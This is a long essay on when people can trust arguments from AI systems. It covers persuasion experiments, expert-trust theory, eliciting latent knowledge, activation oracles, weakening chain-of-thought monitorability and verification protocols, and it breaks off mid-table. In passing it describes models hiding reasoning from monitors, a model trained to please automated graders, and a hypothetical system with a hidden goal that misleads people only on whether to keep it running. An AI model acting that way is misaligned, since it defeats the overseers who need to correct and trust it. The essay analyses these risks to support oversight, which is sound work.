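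Harman's reply leaves some difficulties. Kripke pointed out that a dogmatist could act early and avoid the evidence altogether. The reviewer of Fantl's book calls this "ostrich epistemology". For example, a person who knows that the historians are about to speak could change the channel. One answer draws on I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a person can expect to make decisions at least as good with evidence as without it, if gathering it takes no money, time or effort. Bob Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* adds that it is irrational to intend to do something one can foresee will be irrational, which rules out a plan to discard counterevidence when it arrives. But evidence does take time and effort to read, so an official who receives ten thousand pages from a model may reasonably decline to read them.

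Weak evidence causes a different problem. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still knows it after a short run of heads, so Harman's reply doesn't apply, yet it would be dogmatic to give the run no weight. *Knowledge And Dogmatism* (2013) concludes that no amount of knowledge entitles a person to ignore evidence. Rachel Fraser has raised a further worry, about people who use their evidence to discard some of that same evidence. When Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher measured the charge of the electron with tiny droplets, they discounted some droplets whose results were far from the expected range. This made the measurement more precise, but Fraser thinks the procedure was circular.

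These replies are compatible with Fantl's claim that a person can still know something despite an argument against it that they cannot fault, provided that the argument still carries some weight. Probability theory can make precise how much weight it should carry.

### What an unfaulted argument is worth

Suppose a reader gives a conclusion a 1% chance of being true and then receives an argument for it that they can't fault. Suppose also that true conclusions of this kind come with such an argument 90% of the time, and false ones 30% of the time. Out of 10,000 such conclusions, 100 are true, and 90 of those come with an argument the reader can't fault. The other 9,900 are false, but 2,970 of them come with one too. Only 90 of the 3,060 conclusions with such an argument are therefore true, so the probability that this one is true has risen only to about 3%.

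Bayes's rule gives the same answer for any set of rates. If C is the conclusion and E is the event of receiving an argument for it that one can't fault, then:

P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) ÷ [P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given not-C) × P(not-C)]

The answer is very sensitive to how often false conclusions come with convincing arguments:

| How often a false conclusion comes with an argument the reader can't fault | Probability of the conclusion afterwards |
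|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

At 90%, the argument is no evidence for its conclusion, because the reader would be just as likely to receive such an argument whether the conclusion was true or false. At 0.1%, the reader should accept even a conclusion they had thought very unlikely. Fantl's amateur is near the top of the table, and a specialist reading a short proof in their own field is near the bottom. Two people can therefore fail to fault the same argument and be right to draw different conclusions.

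The rate also depends on how hard the arguer has tried. Suppose only one in every hundred attempts to argue for a false conclusion produces an argument the reader can't fault. A person might make one or two attempts. A model that makes a hundred independent attempts and sends the best has about a 63% chance of producing at least one such argument. The reader sees one polished argument and can't tell how many the model discarded.

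Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured something close to these rates. University students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed some of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was correct. When the model disagreed with a student in their first conversation, the student adopted its answer 84% of the time if it was true and 57% of the time if it was false. Students were therefore only about one and a half times as likely to be persuaded when the model was right as when it was wrong. Being persuaded at that ratio justifies raising one's confidence in the model's answer from 50% to about 60%, or from 1% to about 1.5%.

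In the last conversation of one experiment, each student discussed a question they had been unsure about. The students adopted true answers 76% of the time and false ones 82% of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no sign that being persuaded of an answer was evidence that it was true. These students had at most five minutes per conversation, and adopting an answer is not quite the same as failing to fault the argument for it. An expert with a month to examine an argument would presumably do better.

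### Arguments made to persuade

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, considers what would happen if persuasive but unreliable arguments were everywhere. It starts from the predictions that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes and that such systems may well not be reliably truthful. People who knew this would have an undercutting defeater for many of the beliefs they form through argument, because finding an argument convincing would no longer be a good sign that it was sound. The article also predicts that such systems would encourage motivated reasoning, where people look for arguments that support what they already want to believe.

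Measurements already support part of the first prediction. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK discussed policy questions with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

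The advantage came largely from the amount of information the systems could deliver. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A reader who faces dozens of factual claims in a fourteen-minute conversation can check very few of them, so failing to find a mistake is little evidence that there is none.

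Some evidence also supports the prediction about truthfulness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive. When told to concentrate on facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. But the techniques that made models more persuasive, including this one, also made their claims less accurate.

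However, persuasiveness alone does not undercut a belief. If a system convinced everyone of true conclusions and nobody of false ones, being convinced by it would be excellent evidence. Being convinced becomes poor evidence when true and false conclusions are almost equally convincing. Even then, a belief that starts with an AI argument can have independent support. Anyone who has worked through the calculations for the Jacobian counterexample has a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on how persuasively it was presented.

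People also resist arguments more than the article's scenario might suggest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that people often keep their moral and political views even when they have no answer to the case against them. In the 2026 experiments, about half of those who initially opposed the position still did not support it after an AI system argued for it. This resistance makes people less likely to be misled by clever false arguments, but also less likely to correct their mistakes when they hear good ones.

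*Sophistry on steroids?* takes a more moderate view of persuasive AI. It relied on research that found AI roughly as persuasive as humans, which the 2026 results have superseded. It mainly warns that a few powerful actors could dominate the arguments people use in public debate. That could happen even if no single AI argument were more persuasive than a human one, and it would leave readers with fewer independent critics to consult.

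### Judging the arguer

A reader who can't assess an argument can try to assess its source instead, as people do with doctors and engineers, and increasingly with AI. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that people often use language models instead of traditional search and ask them for highly specialised advice.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons and couldn't judge them anyway. He allowed that the layperson can still gain knowledge this way. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that Hardwig overlooks the reasons a layperson can have for trusting an expert. A patient may have no idea why a doctor's diagnosis is correct but have good reasons to think the doctor knows why. Goldman lists five sources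 of such reasons for someone choosing between two experts who disagree: the arguments they exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, evidence of their interests and biases, and their track records.

**Performance in argument.** Goldman calls it dialectical superiority when one expert answers every point an opponent makes and the opponent never manages an answer. A listener who understands none of the points can still take this as a sign that the first expert knows more, and therefore as indirect evidence for that expert's conclusion. He warns that quick and fluent replies are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without superior knowledge. The warning applies even more to AI systems, which can answer any objection in seconds, whether or not the answer is good. An exchange would be better evidence of expertise if human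 specialists had months to prepare a reply and still failed, or if the opponent was an equally capable AI system, as in the debates that researchers have tested with human judges.

Goldman shows that whether ten experts who agree should be more convincing than one depends on how they came to agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a novice who already knows the guru's opinion gains no further evidence by hearing it from a follower. In Bayesian terms, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

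Agreement among models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a model endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and it endorses a claim that had a 1% probability of being true. The probability rises to 3%. If nine more models with the same error rates also endorse the claim, and all their errors are independent, it rises to 99.8%. If the nine are copies that always give the same answer as the first, it stays at 3%. Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume independence unless there is evidence against it. Goldman answered that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. AI models from different companies also share influences, because they learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among copies but weaker than agreement among independent models. Overseers can estimate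 how strong it is by testing the models on questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistakes.

Goldman treats a degree or professional licence as a kind of agreement in which established experts certify that someone has mastered their field. Test scores play a similar role for AI systems. But a doctor's exam results are informative partly because people who pass such exams have usually learned much that the exam doesn't cover. A model may get the same score without having learned those things, so its score is weaker evidence of untested skills. If no person can follow a system's best work, people have to judge it by its answers to easier questions or by its results.

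**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. An AI system has no financial interests of its own, but the company that sells it benefits if users like its answers. Training can also give the system its own goals, as it did in the version of Claude that learned to please automated graders. Users are poorly placed to notice such influences. In Jones and colleagues' experiment with feedback, students who had talked to a consistently wrong assistant recognised that it was often wrong, but they rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as almost equally likely explanations. The assistant had in fact been instructed to mislead them. Goldman adds that a bias is especially hard for outsiders to detect when a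 whole discipline shares it. If every leading developer trains its models in a way that favours agreeable answers, comparing those models won't reveal the problem.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only an expert can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone who is there that day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something that others don't. AI systems are well suited to this test because they can answer thousands of checkable questions in a day.

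An assistant's track record helps people only if they find out whether it was right. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an assistant was either right in four conversations in a row or wrong in all four. It then argued against a correct answer that the student had been confident about. Students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation gave in 67% of the time if the assistant had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Students who had received no feedback gave in 38% of the time if it had been right and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that may be due to chance. People may never learn the correct answer to questions about which career to choose or about a war that never happened.

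Overseers then have to decide whether a good record on questions they can check justifies trust on questions they cannot check. Readers of a newsletter published by Forethought, a research organisation, debated this for philosophy. One proposal was to trust AI systems on philosophical questions if they reason in ways that have proved accurate elsewhere. A commenter objected that good reasoning may work differently where nobody can verify the answer. Others suggested also testing the systems on philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about, and asking whether the principles the systems follow seem plausible in their own right. Both tests would strengthen the case for trust, but they rely on human judgement in the area where the systems are supposed to surpass it.

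Some philosophers doubt that outsiders can do any of this well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little hope of settling experts' disputes themselves. But it argues that novices who try to judge the experts' reliability instead won't dependably form better justified opinions.

### The case for deference

Refusing to accept an argument also carries a risk, because the person who refuses must rely on some other judgement, often their own. Suppose an AI system answers 98% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 31% of the questions, and the system is right in about 95% of those disagreements. A person who overrules the system whenever its reasoning seems wrong or incomprehensible will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one, even if they explain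 each refusal as a Moorean response.

On this view, insisting on understanding an argument before accepting it often leads to worse decisions. Patients accept diagnoses they couldn't defend, and passengers cross bridges without checking the engineers' calculations. If a system has a better record than a specialist, it seems arbitrary to trust only the specialist because the specialist is human. Strong prior beliefs can also be wrong. Suppose Claude Fable had produced a long, opaque argument against the Jacobian conjecture instead of a map that anyone could check. A mathematician confident in the conjecture might have dismissed the argument and been wrong.

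This case is strong, especially on questions where people have checked the system's record and found it good. But they must still weigh how surprising a conclusion is. If the system endorses 98% of true claims and 2% of false ones, its endorsement raises the probability of a claim from 1% to about 33%. The claim is still more likely to be false than true, but that probability may be enough to act on. A doctor who gives a 33% chance to a system's diagnosis of a rare and fatal disease should order a cheap test for it, without first deciding whether to believe the diagnosis.

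The case is weaker when the system's errors may not be spread evenly. A figure of 98% is an average over questions that someone has checked, which are likely to be routine. An honest system might do worse on unfamiliar questions. A system with a hidden goal could answer accurately almost all the time and mislead people only on the few decisions that affected the goal, such as whether to keep the system running. Its record would look as good as an honest system's until one of those decisions came up.

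## Reasoning in concepts people do not have

A system's record shows how often it has been right, but not what its answers were based on. An overseer who suspects a hidden goal, or who wants to dispute a premise, needs to know how the system represented the case. That information is available, since researchers can read every number inside a network. Putting it into words is harder, because training does not require a network to use the same concepts people do.

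### What a translation can leave out

A network's activations can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers usually look for concepts as directions in that space. If sentences about Texas produce points further along some direction than other sentences do, that direction represents Texas, at least roughly. Training adjusts the network until its outputs score well, and it can produce any set of directions that achieves this. Some directions match words that people use, but others may mix several familiar concepts or track a regularity that nobody has noticed.

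Translating such a direction into the nearest familiar concept can lose the part that matters. Suppose that 90% of the variation in feature 212, the unnamed feature of a brain scan, comes from the thickness of the cortex. The other 10% comes from an unrelated property that nobody has identified, and a patient's risk of relapse rises linearly with that property alone. Feature 212 then has a correlation of about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) with the risk, while cortical thickness has none. Translating the feature as "cortical thickness" captures 90% of its variation but omits the only part that predicts relapse. A psychiatrist could then refute the translated argument by showing that thickness doesn't predict relapse, without refuting the system's own argument.

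People could instead learn the new concept. Carter points out that scientists did this when they adopted germ theory and quantum mechanics. Such changes took generations, but Carter expects AI to compress them into years or months. Chess has provided a direct test of whether experts can learn a machine's concepts.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players lack. They then tried to teach some of them to four leading grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

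Like KataGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and several that it rated lower. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and looked for a direction *v* in the activations that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the network's activation after *t* moves of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is its activation at the same point in a worse one. The product measures how strongly the concept is present, so the preferred line must contain at least as much of it at each step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can meet these conditions. The researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero and strip out irrelevant information.

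They first tried the general approach on familiar concepts. Directions for the presence of particular pieces ordered unseen positions correctly 99% of the time, and directions for the concepts used by Stockfish, another chess engine, did so 76% of the time.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. To test whether a concept was new, they collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then found the main directions in which AlphaZero's activations varied across each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games, whatever number of directions they used. This shows that a concept is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human games, but a player might still understand an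 idea that seldom comes up in play.

Before involving any people, the researchers tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest.

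Each grandmaster then tackled four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and tackled a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 41.7 |
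| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25.0 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 16.7 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 6.3 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's continuations. Some of the improvement could have come from practice or from an easier second set of puzzles.

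One concept the grandmasters studied combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated. The pawn's new position left the enemy king slightly weaker, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster who tried this puzzle had chosen a natural developing move, and called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the analysis. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

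Another concept involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player had not learned the concept, which may take more examples to learn.

So experts can sometimes learn a machine's concept from a few examples, without a name or definition. That would help them contest an argument that uses the concept, because they could judge whether the concept applied to a new case. However, the puzzles measured agreement with AlphaZero. If someone had used the same method to teach how KataGo evaluates ring-shaped groups, the best students would have learned its error.

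The study provides much less evidence about concepts that people cannot learn. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure them, because the candidates included ideas that were already known and ideas that fitted only one position. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and a network may store others in more complicated ways. A grandmaster who fails to learn a concept from four examples might have learned it from forty. Schut and colleagues add that people can't acquire AlphaZero's capacity for calculation, so a person might grasp an idea and still be unable to work out when it applies.

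### Eliciting latent knowledge

A chess student can test a lesson by playing, but when people can't test what an AI system knows, they might train a second system to translate it for them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the central difficulty with this approach in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in 2021 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes certain actions. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer. They hope to get a direct translator, which reports the information in the predictor's activations, but they might instead get a human simulator,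 which reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

| What happens | What a person watching believes | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond is there | There | There |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | The diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | The diamond is there | Gone | There |

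Both reporters score perfectly on the first two cases. The third case would tell them apart, but the people who label the training data would label it wrongly. If they included it by mistake, training would reward the simulator and penalise the translator. They could stage some thefts and label those correctly, which would rule out a simulator of a naive viewer but not a simulator of a viewer who knows about the staged tricks.

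Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed a series of training methods and looked for a way each could fail. If the labellers are given expert training and AI assistance, a reporter could still simulate the better-informed labellers. Penalising complicated reporters might work, because looking up an answer might be simpler than modelling a person, but it could fail if the predictor's concepts are so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated than simulating a human. A penalty on computation time can fail for the same reason. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case and did not find one, though they did not predict that training would usually produce a human simulator.

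The center received 197 proposals in a prize contest in early 2022 and awarded 32 prizes, none at the advertised maximum of $50,000. Researchers have made more progress on an easier version of the problem. In 2023, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. They then fitted simple statistical classifiers, called probes, to the models' activations on questions without Bob. On questions with Bob, the best probe could usually still identify the true answer when the model gave a false one. It recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to fit it.

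That result covers knowledge people already have a concept for, with known answers to fit a probe to. If a predictor represents vaults in unfamiliar terms, people might have neither a matching concept nor known answers for fitting a probe.

### Turning activations into sentences

Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts activations from one model into the input of a second, the oracle, together with a question such as whether the text was positive in tone. The oracle is trained on tasks with known answers, such as predicting the words before and after a given point and answering questions about the instructions the first model was given. Oracles can then answer questions outside their training. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), they have recovered secret information that researchers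 had trained into a model.

Natural language autoencoders dispense with the question. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, training rewards accurate reconstruction, which researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

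FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor did no better than guessing the average activation every time. Nobody has to know the correct description in advance, so the method could in principle apply to concepts that people lack.

But a high score doesn't guarantee a true description. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that the descriptions make verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training doesn't make such claims less frequent. A description can invent details and still help the reconstructor by getting the topic right. In the brain-scan example, the description "cortical thickness" would allow a reconstruction of feature 212 that scored 0.9 but omitted the cause of relapse.

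*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related criticism in its title. A description might single out an activation without explaining what it does, just as a library shelf mark picks out one book without revealing its argument. The paper also notes that the verbalizer and reconstructor are first trained on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that precedes each activation. Those summaries use ordinary concepts to describe what the text contained, so they are a poor guide to an idea that the model formed for itself and that English has no word for.

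Overseers can catch some wrong translations by comparing them with facts they already know, such as text the model was given or a secret they planted. But these tests can be misleading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites evidence that a system could pass existing benchmarks using only the conversation transcript, without the activations, and that verbalizers often report their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's. This is close to the failure that worried Christiano, Cotra and Xu, since a plausible guess from the visible evidence can earn the same score as a translation. A fair test would put the same questions to a model that sees only the transcript, and credit the translator only for improving on that model's answers.

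An oracle's failure to report a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information in an activation from what an oracle can put into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If such an oracle reports no sign of deception, the activation may still contain one that the oracle can't express.

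Experiments on the model itself can reveal that a description omits something, even if nobody can name what is missing. Anthropic's researchers confirmed Claude's hidden step about Texas by changing the internal representation and watching the answer change. One could test a description similarly, by replacing the original activation with the one the reconstructor builds from the description. If the model had predicted a relapse and now does not, the description left out something the prediction depended on. For feature 212, the psychiatrist would learn that "cortical thickness" was an inadequate translation before anyone had identified the other property. An unchanged prediction is less informative, because the reconstructor may have supplied the missing information itself, and the omitted part may matter only for other patients.

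### Reasoning that models do not write down

These tools matter more if chains of thought become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

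One such property is a model's need to write out its working on hard problems. The institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had solved problems estimated to take at most about six minutes.

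*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the same model on a wider range of tasks, again without a chain of thought. It estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that the model completes half the time. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the model did too well for the tests to give a precise figure. The post also cites an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics. Progress has been faster than the researchers forecast. Using data up to April 2026, they had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade.

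A model that can do half an hour's work without writing anything can leave a large part of an argument out of what it writes. It may also write some steps and skip the decisive one. The Stack quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored, compared with earlier models.

Unwritten reasoning seems to come partly from what makes models better. OpenAI's November study, by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, linked it to better-trained base models, meaning those with lower perplexity, which are better at predicting the next word in ordinary text. Lower perplexity is a standard goal of training. Some changes to a model's design also improved unwritten reasoning. A LessWrong post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link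 with perplexity and cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. This design passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can compute more before it writes each word.

Models may also be gaining control over what they do write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found this ability weak in leading models and called the weakness reassuring, since a model that can't shape its chain of thought can't easily use it to mislead a monitor. By November, OpenAI was reporting that this control can increase through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and through training on text written by other models. Wang and colleagues treat control and unwritten reasoning as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models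 grow more capable. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests do not show how often models hide reasoning without being asked.

Written reasoning can also become hard to follow. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published chains of thought in which OpenAI's o3 model repeatedly used words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in ways that readers found hard to interpret. A reader may know every word and still not understand the reasoning, like the doctor with feature 212.

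Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. In the standard formula, that information is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given C),

where C is the chain of thought, Y is the output and H measures uncertainty. The reward is large when reading the chain of thought makes the output much easier to predict. They tried it on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative in different ways, one of them through training that compressed the text. Monitoring improved in all three, and the method also helped with models that had no such problem. The objective has a limit, however. A chain of thought can make an answer predictable without containing the steps that produced it, for example by stating the answer early and then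 defending it.

### Justifications that differ from the reasoning

Most people who receive an AI argument see only the justification the model writes for them. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) compared such justifications with the reasoning that preceded them. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly correct answer. Another model labelled the main pattern of argument in each text, such as an appeal to consequences, an established rule or values.

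For the eight models whose reasoning Henselmans and colleagues could compare, the justification and the reasoning followed different patterns of argument on between 20% and 42% of dilemmas. Appeals to consequences appeared in the reasoning in roughly 8% of cases and in the justifications in 16%. The researchers suggest that models recast their reasons as consequences because these are easier to defend in a short text. Some of the mismatch could come from the labelling, because a single argument can fit more than one pattern.

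The models then answered critical questions about each text, and two judge models scored the answers. Every model defended its reasoning slightly better than its justification. The differences were at most about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale for any quality scored, and they may partly reflect the set-up, since a model defending its reasoning could also see its justification.

A good objection can fail when a model's explanation does not match its reasoning. Suppose a model advises a nurse not to let a visitor stay late and explains that the ward would become too crowded. The nurse replies that the ward is almost empty. If the model's reasoning had relied on the visiting rule, it could concede the point and still give the same advice. To change the advice, the nurse would have needed to argue for an exception to the rule.

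Reading the chain of thought would help in such a case only if it were available and faithful. GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning in encrypted form, so Henselmans and colleagues couldn't compare it with anything. They had only the developers' summaries of the reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and earlier research had found that such summaries can misrepresent the original reasoning.

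## Checking a claim without following the reasoning

When a model's justification may not match its reasoning, an overseer can test the claim itself instead. Some claims, such as 83 × 97 = 8,051, are easy to confirm, but many are not. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how someone with little computing power can test the harder ones by questioning a far more powerful party that may be lying.

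### Questions a prover cannot predict

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) called this kind of exchange an interactive proof. They compared it to a lecture, where listeners can ask questions at crucial points, whereas a book's author has to answer every possible question in advance. In their formal version, one party, the prover, has unlimited computing power and may be dishonest. The other, the verifier, can do only a modest amount of computation but can toss coins.

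Their example concerns remainders. Dividing a square number by 7 always leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4, unless the number is a multiple of 7. These three remainders are called squares modulo 7, and 3, 5 and 6 are called non-squares. Anyone can list the squares modulo 7, but Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no efficient way to recognise squares when the divisor is very large and its factors are unknown.

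Suppose a prover claims that 3 is not a square modulo 7. The verifier secretly picks a number, say 5, and tosses a coin. On heads, the verifier sends the remainder when 5² is divided by 7, which is 4. On tails, the verifier sends the remainder for 3 × 5², which is 5. The prover must say how the coin landed. Multiplying a square by a non-square always gives a non-square here, so a prover who can recognise squares will answer correctly every time.

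Suppose the prover falsely claims that 2 is not a square. It is a square, because 3² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The verifier now sends a square whether the coin lands heads or tails, and each square is equally likely in both cases. The message contains no information about the coin, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

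A good protocol of this kind is *complete*, meaning an honest prover can almost always get the verifier to accept a true claim, and *sound*, meaning no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. Together these properties let the verifier contest a claim without trusting the prover or knowing how it recognises squares. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier only needs to trust that its coin tosses are random.

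In this example the verifier must also hide the coin. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), reports a proof by Goldwasser and Michael Sipser that verifiers who reveal their coin tosses can check the same claims, though they may need a different protocol. The prover still can't know a toss before it happens.

### Freivalds's test

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test in 1977 that works on the same principle and is simple enough to do by hand. It checks the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices and reports the product C:

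- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

The last entry of C is wrong. It should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. To test C without working out the whole product, the verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, called a vector. It multiplies B by the vector, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times the vector. If C is correct, the two always agree.

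With the vector (0, 1), B gives (6, 8), and A turns that into (22, 50). C gives (22, 51), so the test exposes the error. There are four possible vectors:

| Random vector | A times (B times the vector) | C times the vector | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error exposed |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error exposed |

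Each round catches the error half the time, so five rounds all miss it with a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%.

The test catches an error at least half the time, however large the matrices are. If C has a wrong entry in column *k*, switching the *k*th number of any vector between 0 and 1 changes the discrepancy in that entry's row by the size of the error. The discrepancy can't be zero both before and after the switch, so at least one vector in each such pair reveals the error. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method of multiplying takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the test takes three million.

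The model has to commit to C before the verifier picks the vector. If the model had access to the vector (1, 0) beforehand, it could put any numbers in the second column of C without affecting the check.

### Spot checks and human slips

Freivalds's test is powerful because a single wrong entry, wherever it is, makes half of the possible tests fail. Errors in most arguments don't spread like this. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and it violates one of them. An organiser who checks a requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the violation. The chance of missing it in *n* random checks is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which first falls below 5% at 299 checks, so it would be quicker to go through the whole list once.

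People also make mistakes when they check. Suppose a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and any slip leads them to reject a true claim. The chance that a true claim survives falls quickly as the number of checks grows:

| Review | Chance of missing the error if every check is done correctly | Chance that a true claim survives if 98% are |
|---|---|---|
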